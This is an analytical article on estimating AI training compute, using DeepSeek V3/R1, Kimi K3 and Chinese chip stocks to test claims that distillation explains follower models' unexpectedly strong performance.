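# Using compute estimates and scaling laws to bound a follower model's unexplained capability

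## The argument from compute to unexplained capability

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform when developers train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. More training compute generally makes a better model, and the relation is regular enough that researchers can use a model's training compute to predict roughly how well it will do on tests. Some models do far better than predicted. Since early 2025, people have tried to explain this excess mostly in models from Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips than the American companies they are chasing. In such a comparison, the leader is the lab or model at the frontier of capability, and a follower is one that reaches a similar level later or with less compute.

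The argument became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on the 20th. R1 is a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, only months earlier, and R1 came close to matching it. DeepSeek gave scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, or standard tests, and o1 won six of them, by the count in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Yet the cost that people quoted for R1 was around $6 million, which seemed far too small. The reported figure was $5.6 million, and it was for V3, the earlier DeepSeek model on which R1 builds. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that this figure and DeepSeek's low prices together sent technology stocks plunging. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell nearly 17%, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its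 implications for Generative AI* (2025).

DeepSeek's V3 performed better than observers expected from its estimated compute, and they explained the gap in different ways. Some thought DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, found that implausible. Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much compute as V3 and still did significantly worse, which Epoch attributed to V3's better methods, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design innovations. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* repeats his remark in arguing for sanctions.

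### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Estimate the follower's compute. Analysts work from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, or else from the number of chips, the time they ran and their utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves.
2. Predict the capability that this much compute should buy, using the record of other models.
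3. Measure the capability that the follower has, usually with benchmark scores.
4. Compare the prediction with the measurement. The part of the capability that the compute does not predict is the residual.
5. Assign the residual to a cause, such as copying from an American model.

The first four steps are measurements. They can be badly wrong, but better data would fix most of the errors. The fifth step is an inference by elimination, because the size of a residual isn't enough to identify its cause. To attribute the residual to copying, an analyst has to show that the other causes are too small to account for it, or provide separate evidence, such as records of a lab's use of its rival's model. Economists have the same problem in growth accounting, where they subtract the contributions of labour and capital from a country's growth and call the remainder productivity, even though it also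 includes any errors in the data.

### What the terms cover

Training compute is the FLOP that a developer uses for the final training of a released model, excluding experiments and failed runs. Research compute is all the compute a lab uses for development, including experiments, generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) and final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed far smaller budgets, the shares were 23% and 12%. Comparing a follower's final run with a leader's whole research budget therefore overstates the gap several times over, perhaps tenfold, regardless of any difference in skill.

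A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of a text) or benchmark score from its training compute, or from its size and data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits one to 809 non-reasoning models from 2022 to 2025. The formula predicts the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. With scores corrected for guessing, that would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

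Such a curve can also convert a score into an estimate of compute, but a small difference in score then becomes a sizeable multiple of compute. On the same slope, a model that scores 55% where the formula predicted 50% has performed as though it had about 1.8 times its actual compute. A lab might gain those five points by preparing for the test.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better methods or better data. It makes scaling laws go out of date. OpenAI's o1 is an example of this progress, since it far outscored GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions without much more training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to the new kind of training OpenAI had added.

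Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible outputs. Companies that sell access to their models do not expose the information this requires, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so a follower can usually take only generated text from a rival. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the dispute is about followers who distill models belonging to others.

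### The residual as a ratio

Differences in benchmark points are hard to compare across tests, so it is more useful to state the residual as a multiple of compute:

residual = compute a typical developer would need for this capability ÷ compute actually used

A residual of 1 means that the follower is as capable as its compute predicts, while a higher value means it is more capable and a lower value less. Developers think in similar units. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, speaks of a "compute multiplier". The programmer Simon Willison quotes Amodei's example of reaching a given score for $50 million instead of $100 million, a multiplier of two.

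Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower reports a training run of 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its model scores as well as models on which a typical developer spends 8 × 10²⁴. The residual is the ratio of the two, which is 8. If the follower really used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the residual drops to 4. If the benchmarks also overstated the model's capability, and a wider set of tests shows that it matches models that take a typical developer 4 × 10²⁴, the residual drops to 2. Finally, if the typical developer's models were trained a year earlier, and methods available to everyone have since halved the compute required, the residual is 1 and there is nothing left to explain. Errors in the steps multiply and may not cancel, so three corrections of a factor of two were enough to remove the whole unexplained gap.

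The date of the comparison matters in practice too, and Amodei used it to argue that V3 was unremarkable. In a passage quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he assumed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse on the scaling curve than the American models of a year earlier. He multiplied the two and concluded that a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal". His argument is about dollars and his factor of two is a judgement, but the structure is sound. A model can have a large ratio against last year's leader and still have a residual of about 1 against this year's typical developer.

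### What could fill the residual

Six causes can produce a residual, alone or in combination: hidden compute, benchmarks that overstate capability, better methods, ideas learned from others, distillation, and chance variation between models.

Hidden compute makes the denominator of the ratio too small. A lab may misreport a training run or use chips that outsiders do not know about. Just Security reports that a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Chinese labs have also used American chips through cloud providers in third countries and physically carried training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. To whatever extent this is true of a given model, the follower had more compute than analysts estimated, and its efficiency was ordinary.

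Benchmark scores that overstate capability inflate the numerator of the ratio instead. Interconnects argues that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently from American ones because they need the momentum and recognition that high scores bring, and that this makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that distilled models may be especially prone to doing well on a specific set of tests and worse elsewhere. Distillation can therefore inflate benchmark scores as well as add real capability.

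A lab can get better methods by improving its own architecture, data or training, or by borrowing from other labs. According to Denain and Wu, a lab can borrow through publications, rumours, reverse-engineering a rival's model, or simply learning that something is possible. This can happen quickly. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But borrowing mostly reduces the number of experiments a follower has to run. A follower that copies the leader's recipe exactly still needs an equally large final training run to get the same model, so borrowing alone explains low research compute much better than low training compute.

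A follower that distills another developer's model benefits from the compute used to train that teacher, but its own training total doesn't include those FLOP. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". It can also happen unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's own paper on the model (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), says that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not deliberately add such data in the last phase of that training. Whether this counts as distillation is partly a matter of taste. Statistical work tends not to separate distillation from engineering skill. Mertens and colleagues, for example, include teacher models, good data and fine-tuning in what they call a developer's "secret sauce".

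Chance can also produce a large residual. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Some of this spread reflects specialization and deliberate choices about fine-tuning, and some reflects the unpredictability of training runs. If the spread roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in thirteen would show a residual of 8 or more against its own developer's average. Models that perform as expected get less attention, so this argument is disproportionately applied to models that were lucky.

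Other lists group the causes by origin. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates Chinese labs' domestic compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes smuggled compute, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and the help that American models give Chinese developers in their daily work. Most of these fit among the six causes. The last is harder to place, because using an American model to help write training code is not distillation.

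### Two readings of the Chinese case

In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave an official answer to the fifth step, stating in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. Later reporting is consistent with at least part of that claim. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train domestic ones, as China tries to offset American limits on its access to chips. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, "instantly"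 drew accusations in July 2026 that it had reached the frontier by distilling Western models.

China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless". Independent analysts do not generally deny that distillation happens, but several give more weight to the efficiency Chinese labs developed because chips were scarce. In an interview for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group pointed to cheaper versions of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to the others. He said Chinese labs had cut the complexity of those calculations by an order of magnitude because they had less compute. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* takes the narrow gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best American models as a sign of real talent and resources, which distillation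 alone would not supply.

The most useful difference between the two readings is in what they imply would happen if Chinese labs lost access to American models. If distillation is the core of their work, their progress should slow sharply. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that it would not. It says distilled text mainly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. No compute ratio can settle this, because it is a claim about how the gains are produced. Supporters of sanctions have no figure to counter it either. Just Security, which wants the government to act on distillation, acknowledges that the gain from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside".

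## Estimating the compute behind one model

Developers rarely publish how many FLOP they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate the number from either the arithmetic the training requires or the chip time it took. When a developer discloses enough for both calculations, as DeepSeek did for V3, the two estimates can be checked against each other.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and it reads text in small pieces called tokens. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 FLOP more. That gives the standard formula:

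training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because V3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The sum is then:

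6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The higher figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some engineers also count comparisons between a token and the ones after it, which the model never uses, and this brings the total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴. Estimates for the same training run can therefore differ by 25% solely because they count different operations.

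### Counting chip time

The chip-time formula is:

training compute = chips × hours × peak speed × utilization

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, designed to comply with American export rules. Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. At that speed, the cluster would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole run. The training needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the implied utilization is 23%.

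This calculation gives a utilization figure, which can be checked for plausibility. Utilization above 100% is impossible, and utilization well above what other labs achieve would suggest that the developer had left out some chip-hours. V3's utilization is low, at 23%, which led Epoch to remark that the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

The percentage depends heavily on which of the chip's peak speeds is used. An H800 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia sells it in two physical formats with different speeds. Epoch assumed the slower format, PCIe, but Zhao and colleagues later described the cluster as using the faster one, SXM. *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* gives round figures for SXM of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit and half as much in 16-bit. It lowers the 8-bit figure to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ because DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing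 units for communication.

| Assumed peak | FLOP per second | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe format, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| SXM format, 8-bit, without the reserved units | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 20% |
| SXM format, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |
| SXM format, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 34% |

The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is the same in every row because it is calculated from the model's size and the amount of training text. The peak speed would matter much more if the model's size were secret and an analyst had to estimate compute from the chips. Applying 34% utilization, which is right for the 16-bit peak, to the 8-bit peak would double the estimate.

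Zhao and colleagues also published the speed of the training run, so the chip-time method can give a total without assuming a utilization rate. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per chip per second. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed 385 trillion FLOP per second, 39% of its 16-bit peak. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the count that includes attention.

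The comparison can also expose a mistake. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* multiplies 16,000 chips by 54 days to get 20.7 million chip-hours. The arithmetic count is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean a utilization of about 49%, but Meta reported 38%. The chip-hour total evidently leaves out some hours, probably because the 54 days were only part of the run. Meta's own total, cited in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, was 30.8 million chip-hours, which implies a utilization of 33%.

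### Why a sparse model uses its chips poorly

V3's experts are spread over many chips, so the cluster has to send each token's data to the chips holding the right experts and then return the results. Epoch estimated how much traffic this creates. Each token goes to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, as a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes about 10²⁰ bytes. If all of it had gone over the cluster's slower network, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, the transfers would have taken more than 11 days. That figure covers only the outward trip in the forward calculation, and with the return trips and the backward calculation added, the transfers could easily have taken more than the whole 55 days.

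DeepSeek reduced the problem by limiting each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines and by scheduling the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, chips still sat idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step because they had no work ready.

The 8-bit peak is also a strict standard. DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications in 8-bit but kept attention and several other sensitive parts in higher precision, where the chips are slower, so the whole calculation could not have reached that peak. Measured against the 16-bit peak, V3's run was about as efficient as Meta's, even though Meta was training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token and is easier to run efficiently.

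### What DeepSeek could have hidden

All of the run's figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. An outsider can still work out how large a deception would be compatible with them.

Anyone can count the active parameters, because DeepSeek released the model's weights (the parameters themselves). Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take at least about 460,000 chip-hours, even at 100% of the 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that. It also published some of its training software and performance records, so other engineers can judge whether the claimed speed is achievable.

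That leaves the token count, which nobody outside the company can verify. If DeepSeek trained on twice as much text as it reported, it used twice the compute and must also have understated its chip-hours. A tenfold understatement would mean 148 trillion tokens, more than four times what DeepSeek reported for V4 in 2026. I would not rule out a modest understatement, but a very large one would require an implausibly large training set.

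*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the reported figures differently, by applying a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter to V3's total parameter count. This gives 13.4 trillion tokens, from which it predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, both close to the reported values. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers freely depart from the rule. Llama 3 405B, for example, used about 37 tokens per parameter. But the agreement does show that DeepSeek's reported figures are ordinary for a model of this size.

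### The reinforcement learning that made R1

DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training in reasoning. In the main loop, the model writes several answers to each of a batch of questions, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The cost depends on how much text the model writes:

compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter

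When R1 came out, DeepSeek had not published the number of questions or answers per step. Epoch took them from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which used 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each. With 8,000 steps, 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per parameter, the total was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million of chip time. Epoch called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty and warned that the true number of questions might be half that.

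The reinforcement learning compute turned out to be far smaller than Epoch had estimated. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 with a supplement on cost, and DeepSeek's updated *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives the training settings. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 answers per step, where Epoch had assumed 65,536. At Epoch's average length of 4,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. If the average answer was nearer 10,000 tokens, the total would be perhaps 2 × 10²² FLOP, since attention also takes more compute per token in long answers.

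The disclosed chip time confirms that Epoch's figure of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP was too high. The first phase, which produced a model called R1-Zero, took 101,000 H800 hours. To perform that much computation in that time, the chips would have had to run at 84% of their 8-bit peak.

| | Epoch's estimate, January 2025 | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
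| Compute for R1-Zero | 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP | about 0.6–2 × 10²² FLOP, calculated from the settings |
| Cost of turning V3 into R1 | about $1 million | $294,000 |

Epoch's FLOP estimate was 30 to 100 times too high, but its dollar estimate was only about three times too high because a second error partly offset the first. Epoch had assumed that reinforcement learning would use chips about as efficiently as pre-training did, while the disclosed figures imply a utilization of only 1–3% of the 8-bit peak. Low utilization is normal when a model generates text because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a chip producing one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

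Reinforcement learning and the related steps add little to the total for V3 and R1. They took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the combined time and less than 1% of the FLOP. They matter more for later models whose developers devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning. The usual formula omits that compute, and an analyst who converts reinforcement learning chip-hours to FLOP at a pre-training utilization will get a figure many times too high.

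### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its famous figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

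Adding R1's $294,000 brings the total to $5.87 million, so the "$6 million" quoted for R1 in January 2025 was about right as the rental value of the final runs. The dollar figure is less certain than the number of chip hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* prices nearly the same amount of chip time at $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chips.

DeepSeek's report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries, and the price of the chips if DeepSeek owned them. Interconnects guessed that the pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute of the reported run, which would put the whole project at $17–28 million. If the final run made up the same share of the project as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, the project would have cost $24–46 million. Interconnects also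 estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost around $500 million, including staff, electricity, hardware and other projects, and this is the figure to compare with an American company's annual budget.

The US agencies that accused Chinese labs of distillation in September 2026 raised a different objection to the $5.6 million figure. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them as calling it misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. This is fair as a point about accounting, because the figure leaves out all data costs. For example, according to DeepSeek's report, the company distilled V3's reasoning skills from an internal model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of developing that model either.

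The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 holds even if some of the 14.8 trillion training tokens were distilled text, because training on a token takes the same arithmetic whether a person, a DeepSeek model or an American model wrote it. V3 may have learned more per FLOP from distilled text, which would help explain a large residual but would not make it smaller.

The missing purchase cost may also be modest. If DeepSeek had bought ten billion tokens of output at $60 per million, OpenAI's price for o1 when R1 came out, it would have paid $600,000, about a tenth of the reported total. The agencies may instead have meant what American companies spent on research to build the teacher models. That sum would be far larger, and it is relevant to what V3 would have cost a lab without access to those models. SecureWorld notes that the agencies relied on DeepSeek's own report and offered no independent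 accounting. Several of the models the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, also came out after V3's release in December 2024, so their output cannot have been used in the run that the $5.6 million covers.

### Open and closed models

Chinese labs have released the weights of many of their best models, and that makes half of the arithmetic count checkable. Epoch confirmed V3's size from its configuration file, which lists the dimensions of each part. There are 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

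58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

For each token, the model uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of these parameters, and nearly all of the remaining 17 billion. That adds up to the 37 billion that DeepSeek reported.

Outsiders can only guess how large a closed model is and how much text it was trained on. Analysts sometimes infer size from price or speed, but prices can be very misleading. At launch, R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, although they performed about equally well. Epoch attributed most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

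Even with open weights, the FLOP total doesn't fully capture a model's size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models does much better on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to the number of parameters. A sparse model can store knowledge in experts that any given token rarely uses, so it benefits from all its parameters, but the FLOP formula counts only the active ones.

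### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and their American rivals

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to DeepSeek's model card. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, citing the card and the paper, gives more than 32 trillion training tokens, and Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) gives 33 trillion. The formula then gives 9.4–9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same allowance for attention as V3, the top of the range rises to about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The estimate is roughly three times V3's compute, and training at V3's speed would take nearly 8 million H800 hours.

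V4's later training makes its total compute harder to define. According to Kili, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then distilled ten teachers into one model. The teachers' compute can be classed as part of the final training run or as research, depending on convention, but the formula leaves it out.

The compute behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is even harder to estimate. The launch post by Kimi (2026) does not give the number of training tokens, so the compute can only be given as a range. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model's public description, does list 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same active count and number of experts from the released files. The listed dimensions also fit the total, since 92 layers of 896 experts, each with three tables of 3,072 by 3,584 numbers, make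 2.7 trillion parameters before counting the rest of the model.

K3's predecessor, K2, is a reasonable starting point. It had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), which implies 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text, K3 took about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it used 33 trillion tokens, as V4 did, the total was 2 × 10²⁵, and with 50 trillion it was 3 × 10²⁵. Moonshot also claims that K3's design and training give about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency". That figure refers to capability per FLOP, so it shouldn't be multiplied into the FLOP total.

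| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3–4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32–33 trillion | 0.9–1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | assumed 15–50 trillion | 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Leading closed American models | undisclosed | undisclosed | perhaps 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP |

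The estimate in the last row is much weaker than the others. Kimi compared K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and conceded that both were better overall. The developers of those two models publish neither of the formula's inputs, so their compute has to be estimated roughly from spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, or $500 million. At $2 a chip-hour and 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak, that buys about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, shared among all of the company's final runs that year. The range in the table assumes that a single leading model in 2026 took between a third of that amount and three times that amount.

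This spending figure isn't independent evidence either. Epoch AI calculates such shares by converting its FLOP estimates for individual models into dollars, so converting the dollars back into FLOP mostly recovers the original guess. Taken at face value, the two ranges mean that K3's closed rivals had between 3 and 100 times its training compute. Ordinary progress in methods might account for a 3-fold gap, but a 100-fold gap would leave a great deal to explain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimates for the American models.

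## How much compute Chinese labs have

Analysts can use a model's published size to set an upper limit on the compute its developer used for the final training run. To estimate the compute used for everything else, they count chips. Chinese labs buy chips legally from American companies, buy smuggled ones, rent capacity in other countries, and use chips designed in China, but none publishes a full inventory.

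These chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5. An H20, which Nvidia slowed to comply with export rules, counts as 0.15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table gives its figures and a separate Epoch AI estimate of smuggling.

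| Source of chips | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data |
| Smuggling (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases |
| Smuggling (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Simulation from reported cases and the resale market |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million | Simulation from known projects |
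| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and sales estimates |

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on which rows an analyst includes. All the rows together come to about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers have sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 15%, but that is the share of known AI supercomputer performance located in China in early 2025.

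There are two rough checks on the total. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Its author says the estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel. Separately, a reader's comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2025. If the speech used 16-bit speeds, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

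### Lawful purchases and stockpiles

ChinaTalk's lawful total consists largely of chips that Chinese companies bought before successive American rules ended their sale. Before October 2022 they bought perhaps 198,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Over the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted those too, in April 2025.

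The H20s come to only 224,000 H100e, but that figure understates their usefulness. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it very fast memory, which matters more for generating text. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work. The H20 is poor for pre-training, but labs can use it for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which mostly involve generating text.

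Licences granted since then have had less effect than the announcements suggested. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Chinese firms buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that shipments were still stalled two months later over conditions attached to the approvals. ChinaTalk's total excludes pending H200 orders.

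Those orders could quickly change how much compute China has. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's current total compute.

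### Smuggled chips

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways, by counting chips that left lawful supply chains and by counting chips on sale in China.

Epoch based its supply-side estimate on indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

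For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, following a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This gave 700,000. Epoch then combined the two distributions in a weighted blend to get its headline figure of 660,000.

ChinaTalk's estimate is lower mainly because it assumes a different mix of chips. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 smuggled chips and Epoch 280,000, but Epoch thinks about half of its total were Blackwells, which provide much more compute per chip. Both estimates are sensitive to new reports. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

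Customs records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those may be Megaspeed's missing chips, which had been assigned to data centers in Malaysia, so adding this amount to the list of cases could count them twice.

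It is also uncertain how many smuggled chips work together in large clusters. Nvidia does not service them, and each chip failure disrupts a training run that uses thousands of chips at once.

### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest item in ChinaTalk's tally and the least certain. Chinese companies are generally allowed to rent American chips in other countries, subject to screening and limits on how they use them. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American rules do not cap how much they can rent, even for Blackwell chips, and cloud providers do not publish figures. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would disclose it.

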